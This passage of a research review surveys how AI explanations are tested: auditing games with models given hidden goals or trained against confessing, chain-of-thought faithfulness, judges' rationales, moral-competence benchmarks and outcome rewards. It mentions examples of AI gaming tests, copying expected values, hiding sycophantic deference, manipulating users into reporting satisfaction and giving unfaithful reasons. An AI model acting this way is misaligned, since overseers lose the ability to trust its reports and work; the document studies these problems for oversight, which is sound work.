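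The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The researchers found only three of 479 true claims where the descriptions requested by the predictor stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a related problem in testing oracles. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Such an oracle would be useless to a predictor that already has the text.

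This is good evidence against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but it covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

### Why the tools do better in auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, then see whether an auditor can discover it. In Anthropic's game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden motivation that led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips, among dozens of other odd habits. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one.

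The contrast with CHIVE is less sharp than it appears from this game. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI auditor different tools for investigating them. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Tools that read or altered the network's activations raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were easier to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with stronger training against confessing. The best tool overall had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, without looking inside the network. With that tool, the auditor succeeded in 58.0% of attempts.

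When the tools do help, the hidden behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, if a model trained to keep the word "tree" secret has activations related to trees during a conversation that never mentions them, an auditor can look for that mismatch. The cause of Gemma's mistake, by contrast, was already in the prompt. The function contains the word "max", so an auditor would not have been surprised to find the concept of a maximum in Gemma's activations.

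The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it unusually easy to find. Most use fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model further, on material about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training, and found signs of the subject even when the models were processing random web text. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one without it. Mixing unrelated text into the training material removed most of these signs.

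In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different methods to plant the same harmless habits in models, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models in each group showed the habit about equally often. Even so, the tools' success varied widely between methods, and the more realistic methods often produced models that were harder to interpret. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, but the results suggest that a tool that succeeds in an auditing game may not find a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training.

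Another defence of the tools is that they suggest causes for people to test. For example, Anthropic reports that natural-language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. Karvonen and colleagues described that behaviour and three others to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause found with the tool was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a model can often list the right cause, an overseer mostly needs help telling which of the listed causes is right, which is what CHIVE tests.

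### Training models to predict themselves

Researchers can also use counterfactual tests to train a model to explain itself. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) asked a model the same question with and without a planted hint. A second model read the chain of thought from the hinted version and predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state the hint's influence. Training then favoured chains of thought that led to correct predictions.

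One question was whether it is morally unacceptable to eat a donut that your husband was saving for the morning. The user suggested the answer was no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion and gave the same answer, but did not say that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its response to the user's view. The training had not made the model less deferential, but an overseer could now see that it was deferring to the user.

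On one set of logic questions, the second model went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts report a typical improvement of 35 points with hints, but only 2 points when they changed the questions more generally, such as by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals.

These two figures use different scales. The first combines the detection rate with the rate of correctly clearing uninfluenced answers, while the second is plain accuracy. The general result is also weak by itself. On two of the four question sets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its chain of thought became more informative. The researchers trained separately for hints and for general changes, and neither kind of training carried over to the other. Training on hints in favour of an answer also did little for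 hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

CHIVE's more varied examples led to broader improvement. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new conversations, including simulated safety tests unlike the conversations they had trained on. They also improved on planted hints, which their training did not include. On new conversations, they ranked claims about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same text.

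A good ranking did not always mean useful answers. The trained Qwen3-8B reported 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict, with 9% false alarms. The larger model reported only 11% of such cases, because it rarely answered yes.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Before this training, the models' explanations had not helped predictors either. Mayne and colleagues' more positive results may reflect their simpler task, in which models classified cases with a short list of features.

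These experiments also bear on whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. If models had such access, each should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, but neither did.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their models generally explained their own internal features better than other models did, and were generally better at saying whether removing part of an input would change their own answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's design gives it an advantage in describing its own internal states, because it already works with activations in its own format, while any other model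 has to learn to translate them. Whatever its cause, this advantage could still be useful to an overseer, but CHIVE's results suggest that it may not extend to the varied behaviour an overseer would most like to understand.

Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found, in a hint experiment with Qwen3-8B, that the model's explanations kept up with its changing behaviour as long as the training labels matched its current behaviour at least 70% of the time. At 60% or below, the explanations stopped matching either the new behaviour or the old.

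### Whether this is only another behaviour check

A critic could say that these methods no longer examine a model's reasons. The researchers judge every explanation by counting the model's responses, which are the same kind of evidence an ordinary test provides.

That is true, but only the edited prompts show that Gemma's answer depended on the names. Marking its 30 original responses would show that it usually gets the range wrong.

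The critic's better point is that anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model again does not need an explanation to predict the result. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study of models predicting their own behaviour, concedes this. Karvonen and colleagues concede it too, but defend their test as practice for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a safety test without saying so. An investigator cannot easily remove everything that might make a model suspicious without changing the rest of the situation.

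On this view, a tool's failure is more informative than its success. If a tool cannot identify causes when the answers are available, it probably deserves less trust when they are unavailable. But a tool that succeeds might still fail on the harder questions, because those may depend on something inside the model that does not correspond to any one part of the prompt.

An explanation can also save the engineer work, because the hotel's agent might face thousands of situations and the engineer cannot test each one. If the explanation correctly predicts how the agent responds to a varied sample of edits, the engineer has some reason to rely on it for similar edits.

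### What a correct prediction leaves open

The engineer can't be sure how far to extend that reliance. The conditional agent, which works carefully only when a fault comes with tests, might explain that it always looks for the underlying cause. That false explanation would still correctly predict its response to every edit that left the tests in place. CHIVE has a similar limit because it investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses. It would miss an agent that deletes a database once in a thousand tasks.

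Several causes can also act together. Gemma's original error rate was 87%. Replacing only max cut it by 70 percentage points, and replacing only min cut it by 80. These reductions add up to 150 points, more than the original rate, because the error mostly required both names, so it can't be divided into a separate share for each.

Causes are harder to detect when either one is enough to produce the behavior. Suppose the hotel's agent will copy an expected number of nights from either a test or a comment in the code. If the engineer removes only one, the agent copies from the other and the patch doesn't change, so neither source appears to matter. The engineer would have to remove both to see the effect. With 15 possible causes, there are 32,768 combinations to keep or remove, and running each one 30 times would take nearly a million responses.

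An explanation can predict every answer a model gives and still be wrong about how the model produced those answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, although researchers had traced a different process inside the network. Someone who believed its description would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The mistake might lead to wrong predictions only for much longer numbers, where carrying would still work but the model's actual method might not.

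## Judging whether the stated reasons are good ones

Suppose the hotel's agent explains that the booking program gave every February 28 days, so any stay that ran past February 29 was counted as one night too short. The engineer can ask whether this rationale is sound, meaning that the program did this and that the error explains the miscounted stays. The engineer can also ask whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what led the agent to its patch.

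Testing whether an explanation is sound is an outcome check on the explanation itself. It is much easier than testing faithfulness, because the engineer can open the program and look at February. A sound explanation is useful even if it played no part in producing the patch, because it might lead the engineer to look for the same mistake in the program that prints invoices.

### Matching a model's reasons to an expert's

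Many judgements cannot be checked against a single fact, so researchers compare a model's reasons with a human expert's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this for models that judge other models' work. Such a judge reads two responses to a request, lists its reasons and picks the response it considers better. Developers can then use its choices as the reward in reinforcement learning. They usually assess a judge by its outcome accuracy, or how often it picks the response that people preferred.

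Wang and colleagues, many of them at Alibaba's Qwen Team, propose another measure, rationale consistency. They started with comparisons in which experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into points and dropped vague or repeated ones. The researchers then kept the comparisons with three to seven points. Each model they tested gave a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and another model scored how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 to 1.

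A model could score well by writing one broad reason that covers everything. To prevent this, the method allows each reason to match only one human point, and vice versa. It finds the pairing with the highest total score and divides that total by the number of human points. Rationale consistency is the average of these results over all comparisons.

In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements for "Tips", about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The expert preferred Response B and made four points:

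- Response A never named the product.
- Response A used hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Response A went over 100 characters.
- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, so they did equally well on outcome accuracy. o3-mini praised B for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", for its emoji and for separating its options clearly. None of these reasons matched the expert's points, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. o3 noticed A's length, the missing product name and the idea missing from B, which gave it 3 out of 4.

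The difference could matter in training. o3-mini apparently didn't count, and gave B credit for saying it met the limit. A judge like that could reward responses that claim to follow an instruction but don't.

The same example shows a weakness of matching. The user did not say whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words. Response A's four advertisements total about 65 words, so they would meet a 100-word limit. A judge that took the limit to be in words would lose a point for reasonably disagreeing with the expert.

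Across 19 models, rationale consistency generally rose with outcome accuracy, but models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in consistency. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

The measure counts how many of the expert's points a model found, so it does not show that 60% of the models' reasons were bad. A good reason that the expert left out adds nothing to the score. A model limited to five reasons cannot match all seven of an expert's points. Two experts might also prefer the same response for different reasons, so how well a second expert matches the first would be a fairer standard than a perfect score.

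The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching. The ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons by other annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Wang and colleagues say that a judge that gives the right verdict but the wrong reasons shows "deceptive alignment". They use the term loosely, since it normally describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. Nothing in o3-mini's remarks about emoji suggests a hidden goal.

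### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that multiplies two scores. The verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The reasons score between 0 and 1, and they score higher when the ones that match the expert's come early in the list.

Suppose the expert made four points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. After the first reason, one out of one has matched, and after the third, two out of three. The score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the matching reasons had come fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. Because the reward multiplies the reasons' score by the verdict's score, the model gets no reward if none of its reasons match or if its verdict is wrong, however good its reasons are. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

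The table compares a judge before training with judges trained on verdicts alone and on both scores.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general comparisons | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

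The judges trained on reasons also gave better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger of two Qwen models chose correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. This is good evidence that experts' reasons are useful for training, but it does not show that the judge reached its verdicts through the reasons it wrote. Four specific criticisms contain much more information than a single preference, so a judge could learn more from them even if its written reasons don't determine its verdicts. The improvement in its reasons was also small on creative writing, which the training had not targeted.

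A judge could prefer Response B because it looks tidier, then list the reasons an expert would probably give. Training on experts' reasons might even make it better at this. To find out what o3 relied on, the researchers could shorten Response A's advertisements, add the product's name and see whether o3 still preferred B.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A company that only needs the better advertisement loses little if a judge picks it for a poor reason. In moral judgement, though, people usually assess the reasons as well as the choice. Someone who asks whether to tell a dying relative the truth needs considerations to weigh, so a bare "yes" would help little even if it were correct.

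In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper performs well every time he gives correct change, but he lacks moral competence because he does it for repeat business, which is not what makes it right.

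A model can produce something that looks like moral reasoning by a process that lacks the structure of moral reasoning, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. For instance, the model might have learned which phrases usually accompany which dilemmas. Judging its reasons is also difficult because the considerations relevant to a decision depend on its context, and because people around the world who use the same model disagree about morality. Haas and colleagues recommend tests that try to expose a facsimile, alongside tests that look for signs of competence.

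They care about the difference for a practical reason. In a passage quoted by UAB, one researcher's university, they write that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A model that helps to allocate organ transplants will have to rank patients unlike any in its tests. If it ranked the test patients correctly by using their medical need, it is more likely to rank new patients correctly than if it used the wording of their doctors' referrals.

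Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object to scoring models by how well they predict people's moral verdicts. They compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. They divide moral competence into five skills:

1. finding the morally relevant features of a situation
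2. judging how important each feature is
3. explaining why each one matters
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgement
5. recognising what else one would need to know

In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered these questions about 12 published dilemmas. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did better on four. Its advantage was modest even at finding relevant features. The estimates imply that raters would prefer its answer on that skill to the human one about 58% of the time.

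The researchers used the best human answer to each dilemma, which makes the models' results more impressive. But the human answers came from only 22 people, and the raters were not ethicists. People who choose the more convincing of two answers may partly be rewarding good prose.

The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Several models were now significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features, apparently the hardest part of the task, which the published dilemmas had already done. For example, a three-page complaint to a hotel might mention only once that the guest cannot climb stairs, whereas a textbook dilemma would probably open with that fact. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not test the moral reasoning that real decisions require.

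### Moral language and moral choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' moral arguments fit the actions the models choose. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which begin with avoiding punishment and end with universal principles. In one of their six dilemmas, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. A stage 4 argument might be that society depends on people obeying the law, and a stage 6 argument might be that a life is worth more than property.

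Language-model judges placed 86% of more than 600 responses from 13 models at stages 5 and 6. According to the figures Kasat and colleagues use, about 20% of people reason at those stages and about half at stage 4. They attribute this difference to "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn the vocabulary of mature moral thought from training but not the thinking behind it.

Most models' choices broadly matched their arguments. A few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave stage 5 or 6 arguments but chose actions that the researchers associated with stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and treat it as a logical inconsistency.

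This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds. Kohlberg's stages classify how someone argues, and a person at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. A model that appeals to the social contract and then tells Heinz to obey the law has not contradicted itself. To show a contradiction, a study would need to find a model that rejected the action its own stated principle favoured.

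The high stages may also simply reflect how the models were trained and judged. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the language of Kohlberg's top stages resembles the language that developers train models to use, and that judges with similar training may favour it. They also accept that behaviour alone cannot prove ventriloquism.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

A new analysis of MoReBench gives a more optimistic assessment. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a collection of moral dilemmas as a test of how models reason. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma that lists what a good analysis should contain. Leading models' answers earned only about 60% to 75% of the available marks.

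Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this comparison was unfair. The philosophers had tried to list everything that mattered, while the models had written ordinary answers, which seldom mention every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%.

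They also found problems with the human rubrics. MoReBench requires each criterion to be general enough that most good answers would meet it, but GPT-5.4 rated 44% of the criteria as failing this requirement. Some required two things at once. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the low scores did not show ignorance of moral considerations. Their results are weaker evidence that models reason well, because very small models did almost as well as the best ones. Llama 3.2 3B captured 81.2% of the human rubrics' content, even though its ordinary answers scored only 54.4%. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2 and above Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2.

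The test probably measures mostly whether a model knows which considerations tend to come up, which is easier than deciding which of them should settle a particular case. Small models may instead be nearly as good at moral reasoning as large ones, but this seems less likely. A response also loses no marks under a rubric for including irrelevant points. This helps explain why models can capture 89% of the philosophers' considerations but no more than about 40% of the experts' points in the study of judges. In that study, each model gave only a few reasons and had to find the particular faults in two pieces of text.

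The models' rubrics also contained many considerations that the philosophers' lacked. In comparisons with 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the model made and 2,542 that only the human made, a ratio of 2.3. But 2,559 of the model-only points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion. Without that category, the ratio is about 1.6. The counts were almost equal for consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 model-only points and 917 human-only points.

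Zhu and Lazar accept that none of this settles whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. A model could list every relevant consideration and then decide on some other basis.

### Defending a verdict

One way to look for a facsimile is to question the model about its argument. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no agreed answer. A judge model identified the kind of argument each model made, then asked questions that test that kind of argument. If a model appealed to consequences, for example, the judge might ask how likely they were. Two judge models then scored whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient.

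The judges recorded at least one failure in 18.2% of the scored defences, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of these. In most failures, the model hedged a claim after the judge had challenged it. Models rarely contradicted themselves.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile problem does not hold for these dilemmas, because a model that merely imitated moral reasoning should have failed under questioning. That conclusion goes too far, because models learn from a great deal of written debate, and one that can imitate an argument can probably imitate the replies to objections as well. The test would be more informative if the researchers also asked each model to defend the verdict it had rejected. If it did so equally well, its skill in defending the original verdict would be little evidence of why it had chosen that verdict.

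They also compared the reasoning that eight of the models produced before the verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. The two used different kinds of argument in roughly 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences. Some of the mismatch may come from the judge model, which had to choose a single label even when an argument appealed to both values and consequences.

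### Whether a verdict survives rewording

The same three researchers ran a more direct test in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026). They argue that any coherent moral policy should give the same verdict when only the wording of a situation changes. People who disagree about what the model should do can still use the test, because it doesn't require an agreed answer.

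In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a developing chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts, and set each version at five levels of severity. They ran every combination 100 times and counted how often the agent acted.

At one level of severity, rewording a scenario changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. Success in one scenario also did not predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for overall coherence on the chemical leak scenario and 0.21 on one about a financial company's privacy policy.

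These results cover only three scenarios, and the researchers designed each as a close call, where a slight change of emphasis might reasonably matter. Even so, the largest gaps are far too big to be due to chance. This counterfactual test shows that in some cases the wording nearly determined the verdict.

A test of whether a model's arguments are sound could completely miss that its decisions change with the wording. A model might intervene in one version of a scenario, arguing well for preventing harm, and wait in another, arguing equally well for respecting the instructions. Both arguments could earn full marks, although neither would mention the change in wording between the two versions. Across Libert and colleagues' study and the one on defending verdicts, the same nine models could usually defend a verdict but often did not stick to it.

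### What a rationale adds for someone with the evidence

If a checker already has the evidence and the proposed answer, a rationale may add very little. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied systems in which one model answers a question from a set of passages and another model, the verifier, checks the answer. They gave the verifier the same passages and answer each time and changed only the rationale. The verifier then gave a final answer and decided whether the evidence supported it.

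The experiment used 400 questions from three collections, and each question required facts from several passages. Giving the verifier the first model's rationale raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 52.0% on one collection and lowered it by one percentage point on each of the other two. Rewording the rationale without changing its meaning also made almost no difference.

False rationales had a much larger effect. Zhang and Wu altered a name, date or other key detail, or made the rationale point to a different answer. When they instructed the verifier to check the rationale, its decision about whether the answer was supported changed in 34% to 55% of cases. Without that instruction, it still changed in 10% to 22%. The final answer usually stayed the same. For example, a verifier might still give a film director's correct birthplace but reject it as unsupported because the rationale named the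 wrong director.

A verifier is often right to reject a false rationale, but a single decision about support covers both the answer and the rationale. On 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu had the verifier assess the two separately. When they had swapped a detail in the rationale, the verifier judged that the evidence supported 90% of the answers, but it accepted only 12% of the rationales. Its overall approval rate was also 12%, so a reader who saw only that figure would think most of the answers were bad.

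The verifier also made two kinds of mistakes. People examined 42 cases in which the researchers had successfully made the rationale false. The verifier rejected a correct answer because of the rationale in 13 of them, and approved the output despite the false rationale in 16.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its decision about support in only 2% to 8% of cases. Zhang and Wu suggest that it may have worked from the passages and made little use of the rationale. They see this as a different kind of failure, because sending the rationale then serves little purpose. It looks more like an advantage if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it is a drawback if the overseer also wants the verifier to catch false explanations.

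The hotel's engineer should therefore test the patch before reading the agent's explanation, then judge the explanation separately, because whether the calendar works doesn't depend on how good the explanation is. When there are no tests to run, the engineer might learn more from the explanation but would have less to check it against.

### Tying an explanation to a checker

Some claims in a rationale are precise enough for a program to check. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to use this to make explanations more reliable. Their models read a problem, wrote an explanation in ordinary language and then stated a claim in a fixed format. If the problem concerned a computer program, the claim might be how its running time grows with input size. A separate program supplied the correct claim.

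The researchers added a small classifier that read the model's activations over the explanation to predict the correct claim. They then trained the model to make this prediction easier. They hoped the explanation would be tied to the facts if the activations behind it contained the right information.

The first part worked. In an experiment with 12 kinds of claim about code, the classifier scored 98.6% on average, compared with 28.6% without the extra training. It also worked for the game of Go, where the classifier had to predict a Go program's estimate of who was winning, and its accuracy rose from 25.1% to 81.1%.

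The explanations could still be wrong. One model received the code for selection sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item. The model's fixed-format claim, that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, was correct. But its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as proportional to the length. The explanations gave the right growth rate in only about 18% of the examples the researchers reviewed, while guessing among three options would have been right 33% of the time.

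The experiment's design partly caused this failure. The models learned to write from examples that paired code with explanations of other code, so their explanations were unlikely to match their code. The models were also small, and the result doesn't show how often a leading model would describe the wrong algorithm.

It does show that a model's activations can contain the right information while its explanation contradicts it. Giving the classifier's part of the training up to 10,000 times more weight did not improve the explanations, because that part rewarded the model for having the information in its activations, not for writing true explanations. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using the checker to reward what the model writes. That could make false explanations rarer, but an agent that had copied its patch could still earn the reward by describing the code correctly.

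## What rewarding results does to a model's written reasoning

The hotel's agent learned during training to write a chain of thought before each patch. If its developer used an outcome-based reward, the reward was *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the task and *y* is the patch. That formula doesn't include the written reasoning, *t*, so the reasoning could affect the reward only by changing the patch. A careful analysis of leap years and a page of nonsense would earn the same reward if they led to the same patch.

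When an attempt earns a high reward, reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, whether or not it helped. Suppose a model tries a problem ten times and succeeds eight times. It writes "let me double-check" in six of the successful attempts and in neither of the failures. If the developer trains the model to imitate only its successes, the phrase's frequency will tend to rise from six in ten to six in eight, even if the phrase didn't help the model solve the problem.

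*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. When a trait is passed on unchanged, its average changes by its covariance with success, divided by the average success. In the example, the change is 0.12 / 0.8, or 15 percentage points. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics and tested the equation on features of its activations. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, although the size of the change varied.

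Outcome-based reward tends to preserve text that helps the model reach the answer, along with habits that happen to appear in successful attempts. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is accurate or complete for a reader.

### Rewarding results or steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with process supervision before reasoning models became common. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on school mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. Another wrote its own solutions, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer.

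The two versions gave almost equally accurate answers. The version trained on steps was wrong on 22.3% of new problems, and the version trained on results was wrong on 23.5%. People then read solutions that had reached the right answer and found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of those from the first version and 19.8% of those from the second.

In one problem, the model trained on results had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and gave the correct answer of 12. The researchers picked this example because it was especially bad.

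The readers often disagreed about what counted as a faulty step. If we count only the errors that both readers marked, the rate was 7.9% for the version trained on results and 4.8% for the other version. If we count the errors that either reader marked, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The version trained on results did worse by both counts, but how much worse is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues also found a way to improve the steps without anyone marking them. They trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but they matched whether the final answer was right, which it had been trained to predict, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a bad step than to solve the problem. When they used its predictions as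 the reward, 5.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained faulty steps, compared with 12.4% when they rewarded correct answers directly.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not work outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, but in other work the bad step may be what earns the reward. For instance, an assistant could manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied. They therefore recommend rewarding results when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and rewarding steps otherwise. But rewarding steps requires someone who understands the work. A developer can score a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

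The readers were checking whether the steps were sound, not whether the model had relied on them.

### Measuring whether the text is used and whether it is enough

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures that do not require people to mark the steps.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its text. The researchers cut the chain of thought after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that it gives its original answer after seeing only the first *k* tokens, and let *p*_T be the probability after all *T* tokens. Then:

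CIR = (1/*T*) × the sum of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T) for *k* from 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a chain of thought has four tokens, and the probability of the original answer is 10% after each of the first three and 90% after the last. The divergence between 10% and 90% is about 0.53, so the CIR is 3 × 0.53 / 4, or about 0.40. If the probability had been 90% after every token, the CIR would be 0, because cutting the text short would not have changed the probability.

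The average can understate the importance of an early step. If a model does the decisive calculation in the first tenth of its text and the rest is padding, the same change from 10% to 90% gives a CIR of only about 0.05. A low score can therefore mean that the answer did not depend on the text or that it depended only on the beginning.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the text contains enough for someone else to reach an answer. The researchers first delete the answer from the text. They then give the text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If *q* is the question, *t*′ is the text without the answer and *ŷ* is the second model's answer, then:

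SR = 1 if *ŷ*(*q*, *t*′) = *ŷ*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

For example, one model had to solve 91*a* + 101 = 2103. It wrote out the equation, subtracted 101 from both sides and divided by 91, so a reader who never saw the question could still work out that *a* is 22. On a small sudoku, the model wrote only that it would make each row, column and square contain every number from 1 to 4, which isn't enough to fill in any cells without seeing the puzzle. If the second model's two answers match on seven of ten problems, the average SR is 0.7.

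SR is a lenient measure, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A score can be high even when the text leaves out steps that the second model can fill in, or when the matching answers are both wrong.

A model's text can have high sufficiency but no causal importance, for example when the model writes a clear solution and then ignores it. Cryptic notes that the model relies on have high causal importance, but they may be useless to an overseer.

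### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, separately on each of 40 tasks, including ciphers, geometry and puzzles, and rewarded only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

These results show that more accurate answers do not always come with more useful text. In a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its text shrank to a vague plan. By the end of its training on a number puzzle, a Llama model of similar size wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions. However, neither measure fell on most of the tasks, so the results do not show that outcome-based reward generally makes reasoning worse.

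A further experiment helps explain the low scores. The researchers trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training it to reason first. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned first was 18 percentage points more accurate. The model seems to have kept useful text mainly where it improved the answers, as expected when only results are rewarded.

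Only the tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points reliably improved on both sufficiency and causal importance. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all 40 tasks, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in sufficiency, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation for causal importance was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

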